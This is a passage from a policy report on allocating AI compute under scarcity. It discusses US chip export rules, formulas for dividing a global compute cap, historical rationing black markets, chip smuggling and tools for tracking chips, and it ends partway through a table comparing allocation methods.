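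BIS counted chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The limits below come from the archived text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

| Limit for countries in the middle tier | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
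| Small orders, per company per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap for 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap with government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One "national" validated user in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same user in 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

Every country in the middle tier had the same basic cap, so India, with almost 1.5 billion people, could import 34 H100s per million residents, while Luxembourg could import more than 70,000. A government could up to double its cap by giving the US government assurances. Chips installed before 2025 did not count towards the cap. Once a country reached its cap, BIS would refuse further licences.

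Small orders needed no licence, so they did not count towards the cap. A university could buy a modest cluster without using any of its country's share. But 30 unrelated companies, each importing 1,700 H100s, could have brought in as many chips in one year as the country's cap allowed in three.

Large data-centre companies could avoid the country cap by becoming "validated end users". A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for a universal authorisation and build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. Companies from other countries could apply for a national authorisation, which came with a separate quota for each country where they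 operated. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips bought under either authorisation did not count towards the host country's cap.

In return, validated users had to have outside assessors certify every year that their data centres met the security requirements for sensitive US government cloud systems. They also had to stop relying on advanced Chinese chips, report their chip stocks twice a year, and ask permission before training the most advanced closed models outside the United States and its allies. Holders of national authorisations also had to list their customers.

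By 2027 one validated company could have installed more than six times as many chips as the basic cap allowed for everyone else in the country. The cap therefore served mainly to push large buyers into the security scheme, rather than to limit a country's total compute.

The quota would also have become tighter every year. If world capacity kept growing 3.4-fold a year, the chips that filled a country's quota in early 2025 would have fallen by more than 90% as a share of the world total in two years. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 GB200s by December 2025, which is about five times a country's quota.

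### Withdrawal before the first quota

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025)). Chip companies, allies and other partners had protested. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The tiers had also divided the EU's single market by capping Poland and Portugal but not Germany and France.

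BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. Because it never enforced the quotas, nobody knows how many companies would have accepted the security conditions or how many governments would have bought Chinese chips instead.

### H200s for China

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25% of the sales revenue going to the US government. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but reads from memory faster. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth limit matters because an arithmetic limit alone would miss chips that are especially good at decoding.

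To qualify, an exporter has to certify that:

- the sale will not delay any order from an American customer, given normal waiting times, or divert factory capacity from chips for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of those to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample of the chips before export.

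The condition on delays gives every American order priority over every Chinese one, and it would be hard to meet in a severe shortage. The 50% limit ties China's quota to American purchases. If Nvidia has shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it can send 300,000 to China, a third of the combined total. That quota will stop growing as American customers switch to newer chips. The limit applies to each product separately, so it does not set China's share of all compute.

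### Renting from abroad

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether their overseas subsidiaries still needed licences. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia may have acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that a 2023 licence requirement still covered any company that was headquartered in China or had a Chinese parent, wherever it received the chips.

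That requirement did not stop a Chinese laboratory from renting chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to send chips to any data centre that will supply "significant" compute to companies from China or other embargoed countries. BIS will decide each case individually. Data centres that already supply that much compute have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

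The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites, which would be useful for serving customers but poor for training a large model. The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. Chips rented for recommendations can also train a language model, so someone would have to check what the chips are running.

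BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor could install in Malaysia without one.

BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). The rule's details may change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

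Congress wrote export law mainly for goods and technology that cross borders. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about existing data centres open to challenge. The Remote Access Security Act would address cloud rental directly. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

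### What the limits have done to Chinese laboratories

The evidence about the new rule is mostly predictions. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its competitor Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not released it by 26 November. One source partly blamed American laboratories' defences against distillation, and expected the chip rule to delay the model until early 2027 or later.

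The rule had been in force for only a week, so it is unlikely to explain much of the existing delay. According to the sources, two restrictions also hit the same companies at about the same time, so it will be difficult to measure the effect of either. Z.AI has released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with 2 trillion to 3 trillion. A compute limit gives a laboratory a strong reason to look for such savings. China also has its own chips, which its government helps to allocate.

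### Shares under different formulas

The United States can set export quotas alone because it controls the technology. Countries would have to negotiate a cap that also limited American compute, and they would need some basis for dividing the total. Suppose they agreed to allow 10 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States had about 75% of high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the EU less than 5%. In Epoch AI's May 2025 count of known clusters, China's share was about 15%. The table combines these figures with United Nations population estimates for 2025 and the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 figures for economic output, at market exchange rates.

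| | By existing stock | By population | By economic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.5 million (75%) | 0.4 million (4%) | 2.6 million (26%) |
| China | 1.5 million (15%) | 1.7 million (17%) | 1.7 million (17%) |
| India | Part of the remaining 1 million | 1.8 million (18%) | 0.35 million (3.5%) |
| Everyone else | Part of the remaining 1 million | 6.1 million (61%) | 5.4 million (54%) |

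China's share hardly changes under the different allocation rules, while the American share ranges from 4% to 75%. Most of the argument would therefore be about how much the United States should give up and which countries should receive it. India would receive about five times as much compute if it were divided by population rather than by economic output.

Countries could also dispute the measurements used in each formula. The stock figures omit clusters that researchers can't find, and they count chips by location, so a Malaysian data centre used mainly by Chinese customers counts as Malaysian. If negotiators adjusted output for price differences between countries, China's share would rise to about 20% and the American share would fall to about 15%. That adjustment alone would reduce the American allocation by 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

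A growing total would make some of these losses temporary. If the total could quadruple each year, roughly the pace in Plan A, the American share by output would reach 10.4 million after one year, more than the country had at the start. Even the share by population would exceed the original American stock within three years.

Governments in a race care about their position relative to rivals. A split by existing stock would give the United States five times as much compute as China, while a split by population would give China four times as much as the United States. Growth in total compute wouldn't change either ratio.

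Countries could also bid for permits. Companies in rich countries would probably buy most of them, but the revenue could be divided among all countries by population. If 10 million permits sold for $5,000 each, they would raise $50 billion, and India's share would be $9 billion. If India instead received 1.8 million permits free, it could sell them all at that price for the same amount, or keep some and use the compute itself. But a permit would not oblige anyone to sell India chips, so the agreement would also have to guarantee access to them.

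Income per person is about thirty times higher in the United States than in India, so willingness to pay is a poor measure of need. A formula based on need might instead count researchers without computers, or people whose languages current models handle badly. But governments would supply most of the evidence for their own claims and could exaggerate, as American agencies did about their need for steel even when they were fighting on the same side. A country may also need AI services without needing chips within its borders, because a data centre abroad can provide those services.

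### Robots, compute and the choice of principle

Plan A would cap both compute and robots, and each country would then auction its permits. At least one sympathetic reviewer expects the robot caps to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because there is no obvious way to divide them between the United States and China.

China has more than 2 million industrial robots, about five times as many as the United States. Caps based on existing stock would preserve China's lead in robots and the American lead in compute. Caps based on population would allow China about four times as much of both as the United States. China would therefore want caps based on stock for robots and on population for compute, and the United States would want the reverse.

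Two countries could agree that each keeps its lead, one in compute and the other in robots. The value of that exchange depends on which turns out to matter more. The countries would also have to decide whether a driverless car or a simple factory arm counts as a robot. Negotiators could make the first agreement simpler by leaving out robots for a year or two, but they would lose the chance to trade one concession for the other.

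### How governments divided emissions

Climate negotiators have never agreed on a worldwide formula for dividing emissions cuts. Before the Kyoto conference of 1997, Brazil proposed dividing cuts among rich countries by their past contribution to warming. Other proposals would have moved all countries towards equal emissions per person. The Kyoto Protocol instead listed targets that governments had negotiated one by one. By 2008–12, the EU was to emit 8% less than in 1990, the United States 7% less and Japan 6% less, while Australia could emit 8% more. China and India had no binding targets. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against joining an agreement that left out developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

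The choice of base year gave some countries a windfall. Russia's target was its 1990 emissions level, but Soviet industry had since collapsed, so Russia received far more permits than it needed. A compute agreement based on chips installed at a future date would encourage countries to buy as many as possible before the count. At 3.4-fold annual growth, a six-month delay in setting the baseline would add about 84% to the total even without such a rush. An earlier date would reduce this incentive but would favour the United States, which already has most of the chips.

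The EU divided its own Kyoto target among its 15 members. Researchers at Utrecht University provided a starting point by treating power stations, heavy industry and other emissions separately. For the other emissions, they assumed that countries would move towards equal amounts per person. Governments then bargained, and by 1998 Germany had accepted a 21% cut while Portugal was allowed to emit 27% more. These countries already shared a budget and courts, and they could return a concession in many other negotiations. The United States and China have far fewer shared institutions and negotiations of this kind.

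Negotiators could treat different uses of compute separately, for example by dividing compute for everyday services by population or output and giving the main rivals equal limits on frontier training. This would avoid using one formula to settle both access to AI services and the balance of power, but inspectors would have to tell the two uses apart.

The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own emissions target. Nearly every country joined, but the UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that meeting all the pledges would lead to warming of 2.3 to 2.5 degrees Celsius, well above the agreement's goal. Voluntary limits seem even less promising for frontier compute, because a country that held back alone could quickly fall behind a rival.

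### Allies, customers and poorer countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to keep most AI infrastructure among themselves. They argue that the countries hosting it will shape who controls AI and what values it reflects, and that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, which would raise the risk of accidents. They think no democracy can build everything alone, so allies should coordinate investment, safety research and incident reporting. They don't call for a faster build-out overall. One of them advised the US commerce secretary when her department wrote the Diffusion Rule.

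Permission to buy chips is not enough to give a country compute. Germany and France had no cap under the Diffusion Rule, yet the EU has little compute, largely because permits and grid connections take so long. In one financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre $543 million over its life, compared with $441 million for a doubling of electricity prices. These figures are tentative, but even a three-month delay costs $178 million in the model, which suggests that slow export licensing could be expensive for the countries that now need licences.

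Supporters of wider sales think refusing customers weakens American influence. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) calls for the worldwide adoption of American AI technology and standards, partly to strengthen alliances. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company would gain from the sales, has argued that export controls encouraged Chinese competitors. The disagreement with those who would restrict sales depends largely on how many chips China can make. If China can fill the orders the United States refuses, refusing them mainly moves customers to Chinese suppliers. Otherwise, each refusal reduces the compute available to Chinese laboratories or to countries that might rent it to them. Smuggling weakens the case for quotas either way.

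Neither position gives poorer countries their own claim. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a United Nations advisory body reported that none of the 100 largest computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country. It proposed a global fund to help these countries get computing power, data and training. Plan A would send them cash instead, as part of its dividend. The argument for sharing is that AI's risks and economic disruption will reach people who have no say in how the leading countries use it. An international cap would strengthen that argument, because it would stop latecomers from building as much as the leaders already had.

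The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a precedent. It gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and richer countries later paid into a fund to cover the cost. The arrangement helped bring in countries that had done little to cause the problem but could have made it much worse. Countries that might host unregistered data centres would have similar bargaining power in negotiations over a compute cap.

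A reserved share of chips would do little for a country that lacked the electricity to run them, and rich countries would worry about where the chips ended up. Poorer countries could instead receive guaranteed hours in secure data centres abroad. Reserving 5% of the 10 million H100-equivalents would provide 500,000 at any time, ten times the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for one country. But the host government could cut off access during a dispute. Cash would let recipients spend on schools or power lines if those mattered more, but it would not guarantee them compute in a shortage. A country could reduce both risks by taking part of its share in money and spreading its reserved hours among several hosts.

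## Black markets and enforcement

Export limits, ration budgets and compute permits all leave some people willing to pay for more compute than the rules allow them, so breaking the rules can be profitable. Smugglers already take AI chips into China, forgers supplied American motorists with counterfeit gasoline coupons in the 1940s, and thieves broke into Europe's carbon registries. An authority has to make evasion unprofitable, which it can do only if it has records of who has the chips.

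### When cheating pays

A person who cares only about money will obey a rule if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of being caught, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from cheating. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that servers with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips were selling in China for about 50% more than in the United States. Suppose a server costs $300,000 legally and sells for $450,000 where it is banned, so that *G* is $150,000. If officials catch one smuggler in ten, the penalty must exceed $1.5 million per server. American law limits the civil fine for an export violation to about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. On this sale the limit would be $900,000, which deters smuggling only if officials catch more than one smuggler in six. Courts can also impose up to 20 years in prison, which matters more to an individual than to a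 company.

Seizing the goods makes deterrence easier. A smuggler whose server is seized before the buyer pays makes no profit and loses $300,000. With the same one-in-ten chance of being caught, a penalty of $1.05 million is then enough to deter smuggling.

Stricter enforcement can also raise *G*. When fewer servers get through, buyers bid more for the rest, so smuggling becomes more rewarding for those who continue. A rising premium may therefore mean that enforcement is working.

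A laboratory that hides chips from a permit scheme faces the same calculation. If permits cost $1 per chip-hour, hiding 10,000 chips for a year saves $87.6 million. With a 20% chance of detection, the fine has to exceed $438 million, or $5 per hidden chip-hour, to deter it. In the American sulphur market, continuous monitoring made detection almost certain. Permits there mostly sold for less than a tenth of the $2,000 penalty, so the penalty would have deterred cheating even if officials had caught only one offender in ten.

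Raising fines deters violations only up to a point, because a small company can't pay $438 million and a laboratory that expects to win a race may not care about the fine. Beyond that point, the authority has to raise the chance of detecting violations, preferably early enough to stop a training run.

### Gasoline on false coupons

The best-documented black market in ration currency was the one in wartime gasoline coupons. Like grocers, station owners had to hand in their customers' coupons to restock. An owner who had sold gasoline without coupons could cover the shortfall with stolen or counterfeit ones, which usually cost 8 to 15 cents each.

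The most common estimate is that about 5% of gasoline was sold on false coupons. Gronek, in *Black Markets during World War II*, attributes this figure to a statement OPA published in November 1943, and also cites an estimate of 8% from a 1946 study by James Maxwell and Margaret Balcom. American Heritage's *Sorry No Gas* applies the 5% estimate to a civilian allocation of 50.4 million gallons a day, which gives about 2.5 million gallons a day at the black market's peak. But the article's consumption figures imply that civilians used only about 32 million gallons a day in 1943, which would put the black market at 1.6 million gallons a day.

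Stolen coupons could have supplied a large part of this trade. In the first 18 months of rationing, thieves robbed local boards 650 times and took coupons for 300 million gallons, or about 550,000 gallons a day. Many boards held far more coupons than they needed, and one had enough for 137 years. Late in 1944, OPA was also finding counterfeit coupons for 1.5 million gallons a week.

*Newsweek* quoted Chester Bowles, the head of the Office of Price Administration, as estimating in spring 1944 that trade in illegal coupons came to $1 billion a month. This widely repeated figure cannot be right, because it works out to about 66 cents for every gallon of gasoline allotted to civilians, whether or not it was sold legally, when a gallon cost about 20 cents at the pump.

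At first, banks destroyed the coupons that dealers deposited, which also destroyed the evidence of fraud. The Office of Price Administration (OPA) later set up verification centres in its eight regional offices, where staff examined the deposits for stolen and counterfeit coupons. It also printed coupons on paper marked with ink that showed only under ultraviolet lamps, and it maintained that counterfeiters never copied the paper. When staff traced bad coupons to a dealer, OPA could fine the dealer, reduce the station's next deliveries or close the station.

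Other measures made each coupon easier to trace. According to Automobile and American Life's *The Black Market* (2015), OPA asked drivers to endorse their coupons, and it put serial numbers on those for people with larger rations. *Gasoline Rationing in the United States, II* (Maxwell and Balcom, 1946) also discusses invalidation cycles. Cancelling old coupons limits how long a stolen or forged one can be used. American Heritage reports that the campaign was having an effect by the winter of 1944–45.

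### Who broke the rules, and how many were caught

Marshall Clinard, a sociologist who studied these violations, had run the Analysis and Reports Branch of OPA's Enforcement Department, as he notes in *Sociologists and American Criminology* (1951). His book *The Black Market* treats violations of price and ration rules mainly as white-collar crime by established businesses, although professional criminals supplied many of the gasoline coupons. He concluded that between one in five and one in two station operators had broken the rules at some time. This is compatible with the 5% estimate if most of them cheated only occasionally.

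More than 4,000 stations lost their licences over the war, according to Automobile and American Life. There were about 225,000 stations, so Clinard's range implies that 45,000 to 112,500 operators cheated and roughly 4% to 9% of them lost their licences. If that were the only penalty, it would have deterred only operators who valued their licence at more than 11 to 28 times the illegal profit. Operators also risked fines and reduced deliveries. Drivers had much less to fear. Only 32,500 lost their coupons, and Bowles told the Senate in 1944 that OPA issued gasoline rations to 39 million (*Statement of Chester Bowles*).

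The Independent Institute counts 259,966 sanctions by the Office of Price Administration (OPA) between February 1941 and May 1947. Gronek, citing a 1951 report on price and rent controls, gives 280,724 enforcement actions. The lower count ends on the day the agency closed, so it may come from the statistical summary in the OPA's *Twenty-Second Quarterly Report for the Period Ended May 31, 1947* (1947). Neither total measures ration fraud alone, because the OPA also policed prices and rents.

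The Independent Institute also cites the historian Richard Lingeman's figures that OPA charged one in fifteen businesses and warned one in five. Applied to the 3 million establishments that Bowles reported, those rates would mean 200,000 charges and 600,000 warnings. OPA had fewer than 3,000 investigators in December 1943, or about one for every 1,000 establishments. If each had visited one establishment every working day, a business could have expected a visit about every four years.

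These totals depend on how hard officials looked as well as on how often people cheated. The chief investigator in Massachusetts said OPA won 96% of its black-market cases in court, but Gronek points out that the agency may have brought only the obvious ones. The economic historian Hugh Rockoff warns that any estimate of black-market activity has a wide margin of error.

People also obeyed more readily when they thought the system was fair. Bowles later judged that 2% to 5% of the population was dishonest, 20% would obey any regulation, and 75% wanted to be honest but didn't want to be taken for fools. In 1942, 200 members of Congress caused an outcry by obtaining cards for unlimited gasoline. The next year, a ban on pleasure driving in the East proved unenforceable and made rationing less popular. A compute authority that exempted well-connected laboratories could expect less cooperation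 from everyone else.

### Why Britain had less evasion

Britain seems to have controlled prices with less evasion than the United States. Mills and Rockoff (1987) considered several explanations in *Compliance with Price Controls in the United States and the United Kingdom* and concluded that the main reason was Britain's stricter control of the whole economy. British officials controlled every stage of production, limited the range of products at each stage, and put relatively more resources into management and enforcement.

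When officials control each stage of production, they can compare sellers' records with buyers' records. If a mill reports selling enough cloth for 1,000 coats and its customers report making only 800, inspectors can check the mill and its customers for the missing cloth. A short list of standard products also makes it harder for a manufacturer to hide a price increase by using worse materials.

Mills and Rockoff tested the enforcement part of their argument with data from 1915 to 1960. In both countries, prices were lower when officials brought more cases relative to the size of the economy, after allowing for the money supply, interest rates and income. They claim only that this is consistent with their explanation. Their study concerns price controls, so it applies to rationing only by analogy.

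Gronek cites a Department of Agriculture estimate that 20% of American meat reached the black market, far above the estimates for gasoline. Cattle came from farms all over the country, and an illegal slaughterhouse was easier to set up than an illegal refinery. Advanced chips are more like gasoline, since TSMC makes most of them in a few factories. But they then pass through server makers, distributors and resellers in many countries, so checking only Nvidia's first customer leaves most of the supply chain unmonitored.

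Britain's approach was intrusive. In his book *Drastic Measures*, Rockoff concluded that a modern state can hold prices down in a large wartime boom only through "a drastic regimentation of economic life". Controlling a few types of chip would require much less regimentation than controlling food, clothing and fuel.

### Fraud and theft in the European carbon market

Europe's carbon permits existed only as entries in electronic registries, so nobody could print false ones. Criminals found other ways to profit from them.

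The larger fraud involved value-added tax. Traders bought permits tax-free from another EU country, sold them at home with the tax added, and disappeared before handing the tax to the government. At a 20% tax rate, a trader kept €3 on the sale of a €15 permit, and permits could change hands many times a day. In December 2009 the European police agency, Europol, estimated that governments had lost about €5 billion in 18 months and that fraud accounted for up to 90% of trading in some countries. France's public auditors later put the French loss at €1.6 billion.

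France and Britain stopped charging value-added tax on carbon permit trades in 2009. In 2010 the EU allowed every member state to make the buyer, instead of the seller, account for the tax. Under this rule, sellers no longer collected the tax, so they could not disappear without passing it on to the government.

Thieves also took the permits themselves. In November 2010 they stole 1.6 million permits from the Romanian account of the cement company Holcim, and in January 2011 they took about 475,000 from an account in the Czech registry. The European Commission suspended most transfers across the EU on 19 January. It estimated that about 2 million permits, worth nearly €30 million, had recently been stolen. National registries reopened over the following months, after showing that their security had improved.

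The EU replaced the national registries with a single one in 2012. It required a second person to approve many transfers, delayed some so that victims had time to react, and let firms limit transfers to a list of trusted accounts. Since 2018, EU financial-market rules have also covered trades in permits for immediate delivery.

Neither crime allowed extra pollution, because a stolen permit still covered only one tonne. Stolen compute permits could do more harm by letting a laboratory that had failed its safety test start a large run. An authority would therefore have to check who is buying a permit and, when the run starts, who is using it. Transfer delays would be acceptable for monthly permits but would disrupt a market that reassigns chips by the hour.

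### Smuggled AI chips

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If those were all H100s, they would be almost three times the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for one country. The range is so wide that the trade could double from one year to the next unnoticed.

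The *Financial Times* found that Chinese buyers obtained at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after the United States tightened its rules in April 2025. It also reported the 50% premium on B200 servers. Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products makes no technical or economic sense, because the company services only authorised products. The lack of support would make smuggled chips less valuable, but the premium suggests that many buyers wanted them anyway.

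Prosecutors have brought larger cases as the trade has grown. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. President Trump allowed H200 sales to China the same day. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers to China. The indictment describes sales of about $2.5 billion to a company in Southeast Asia, though prosecutors do not allege that all of those servers reached China.

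At roughly $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth $4.2 billion, so the Texas case amounts to less than 4% of one year's estimated trade. The comparison is rough because the case and the estimate cover different periods, and investigators may disrupt shipments without a public prosecution. Still, it suggests that smugglers have faced a low chance of punishment. In 2025, CNAS found that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

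Legal sales can reduce smuggling without policing. A Chinese company that can buy an H200 under licence has little reason to pay a smuggler for one, unless it can't meet the conditions. But the United States would be allowing sales it had set out to prevent, and smugglers could still profit from newer chips.

### Tools for tracking compute

An authority could combine several tools, since no single tool shows both where every chip is and what it is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews and rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms, and the table uses its ratings for cloud records, customer checks and on-chip meters.

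| Tool | Readiness | Main gap | Cost in privacy and secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Could start now for new chips | Does not show what a chip is doing | Reveals how many chips each firm has |
| Cloud billing records | Deployable now | Miss private data centres and customers who use several providers | Reveal how much each customer uses, but not its data or code |
| Customer identity checks | Near-term | Providers would have to share information | Reveal owners, key staff and stated purpose |
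| Location checks | Nvidia has developed optional software | Depend on the chip being connected | Reveal a chip's approximate location |
| On-chip meters | Need research and development | Miss chips already sold | Could record use in detail; buyers may fear remote control |
| Inspections | Possible now, with enough staff | Miss undeclared sites and changes between visits | Expose equipment, layout and sometimes the work itself |
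| Whistleblowers | Possible now where the law protects them | Work poorly for small, secret groups | May expose trade secrets, though only to the regulator if reports are confidential |

OPA's flowback system would suit chip sales better than sales of chip time, because distributors restock often. Suppose a distributor receives 10,000 chips and its customers register only 9,200. The manufacturer could withhold 800 from the next delivery until the distributor accounts for the missing chips, much as OPA reduced deliveries to gasoline dealers. The authority would also need to record when chips are resold or scrapped.

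Plan A would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Astral Codex Ten compares this to American controls on drugs such as Xanax, which create a lot of paperwork but affect few people's freedom. The author guesses that chip companies would go from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance, and that prices would rise by a few percent. The comparison is less reassuring about evasion, since people diverted prescription opioids on a large scale despite similar controls. However, Plan A would eventually let the United States or China halt the chips remotely, and drug regulators have no equivalent power.

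Registries can probably leave out phones and laptops for now. Astral Codex Ten cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. The largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips.

Cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types, power and network traffic. Ansari describes a proposal for them to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could still stay below the threshold by splitting its work among several providers, so a regulator would have to combine the providers' records. The result would be a valuable list of every laboratory's computing, which the regulator would need to protect as carefully as the EU now protects its permit registry.

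Software can also guess what a customer is doing from power use, network traffic and chip activity. In one set of tests, classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are training runs that should have been reported, and the software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would flag 95 of those training runs and 495 other jobs. Investigators could use the flags to decide where to look, but not as proof. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who try to evade them.

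A trusted server can check a chip's location by timing its reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. Nvidia disclosed in December 2025 that it had built optional software for customers that could estimate a chip's location this way. Confirming that a chip is in the right country reveals little about a laboratory's work. A chip that stops answering may have been smuggled, broken or disconnected for security, so someone has to follow up.

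**On-chip meters.** H100s already have counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips. Engineers designed these to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. One proposal would spread about 10,000 security blocks across each chip, each deducting from a licensed computing allowance. At up to 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to check everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

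Ansari cites estimates that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If capacity keeps growing 3.4-fold a year, chips sold before the meters arrived would make up less than 1% of the total after four years. But if algorithms also kept improving sixfold a year, each of those old chips would by then do about 1,300 times as much useful work, so an authority would still have to track them.

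Foreign buyers may also refuse metered chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. Ansari recommends meters that reveal tampering, backed by inspections, because no government can guarantee that a chip will resist another state's engineers.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If 1% of the chips registered at a large site are missing, checking 300 serial numbers at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. A few hundred large data centres would also be far easier to cover than OPA's 3 million businesses. Checking what a chip is running, unlike checking its serial number, can expose a laboratory's most valuable research. To limit this risk, the authority could use inspectors with no ties to competitors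 and let them take away only agreed measurements.

Whistleblowers can expose a hidden cluster because it needs engineers, electricians and managers. If 200 people know about it and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the authority has an 87% chance of hearing about it that year. If only ten people know, the chance is about 10%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, and in 2025 senators proposed a similar reward for tips about export violations. Rewards will achieve less in a country where the government is hiding the cluster.

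### Which methods tempt people most

Banning some buyers completely creates the strongest motive to cheat, because they have no legal way to get the chips and will pay up to what the computing is worth to them. Export controls on the newest chips are the clearest example.

Rationing at a low price tempts nearly everyone who receives an allotment to resell it. In the cloud market described earlier, a customer who rents a chip for $3 an hour could sublet it for $5. An official who allots 10,000 chips for a month at $3 an hour gives the recipients a discount worth $14.4 million, so applicants also have a reason to offer bribes. Legal resale would remove the motive for secret subletting, but it would increase the reward for getting an allotment by fraud.

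A winner who pays the clearing price in an auction gains little by reselling to an ordinary customer. Bidders whom the rules exclude or limit have the strongest motive to cheat, and they may use another company as a front. Bidders may also collude, as some did in spectrum auctions.

Under tradable permits, a laboratory saves the full permit price on every chip-hour it hides, even if it received its permits free. The temptation to hide use therefore grows as the authority tightens the cap and the permit price rises. Hidden use under a safety cap also matters more than illegal subletting in a physical shortage, because it adds to the total the authority is trying to limit, whereas subletting only moves existing chips from one user to another.

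Permits also leave the best records, if someone measures use independently. The authority can compare the permits each laboratory surrenders with the laboratory's cloud bills and with readings from the authority's own meters. A mismatch is evidence of cheating. Points with flowback allow a similar comparison. Auction records show who won and what they paid, but not what happened to the chips afterwards. Priority ratings leave the worst records, because officials have no total to check the ratings against.

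## One shortage allocated by each method

The records of wartime metals, spectrum and carbon are hard to compare because each concerned a different good in a different market. This section applies all the methods to one invented shortage.

An authority has 100 identical units of compute to allocate for one year. Three laboratories and a research pool representing universities could use 250 units in total. Dollar amounts are in millions.

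| Applicant | Best uses | Further uses | Honest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 60 units worth 50 each | 40 units worth 20 each | 100 |
| Laboratory B | 40 units worth 40 each | 40 units worth 15 each | 80 |
| Laboratory C | 30 units worth 30 each | 20 units worth 10 each | 50 |
| Research pool | 20 units worth 45 each to society | None | 20 |

The research pool can pay only 5 per unit, though its work may be worth more than that. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a question about how antibiotic resistance works, which can be enormously valuable to society but earn nothing for the person who asks it.

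An authority that knew all these values would give 60 units to A, 20 to research and 20 to B, for the highest possible total value of 3,000 + 900 + 800 = 4,700. In practice, an authority doesn't know the values, so it needs a method for allocating the units.

| Method | A | B | C | Research | Unused | Total value | Revenue |
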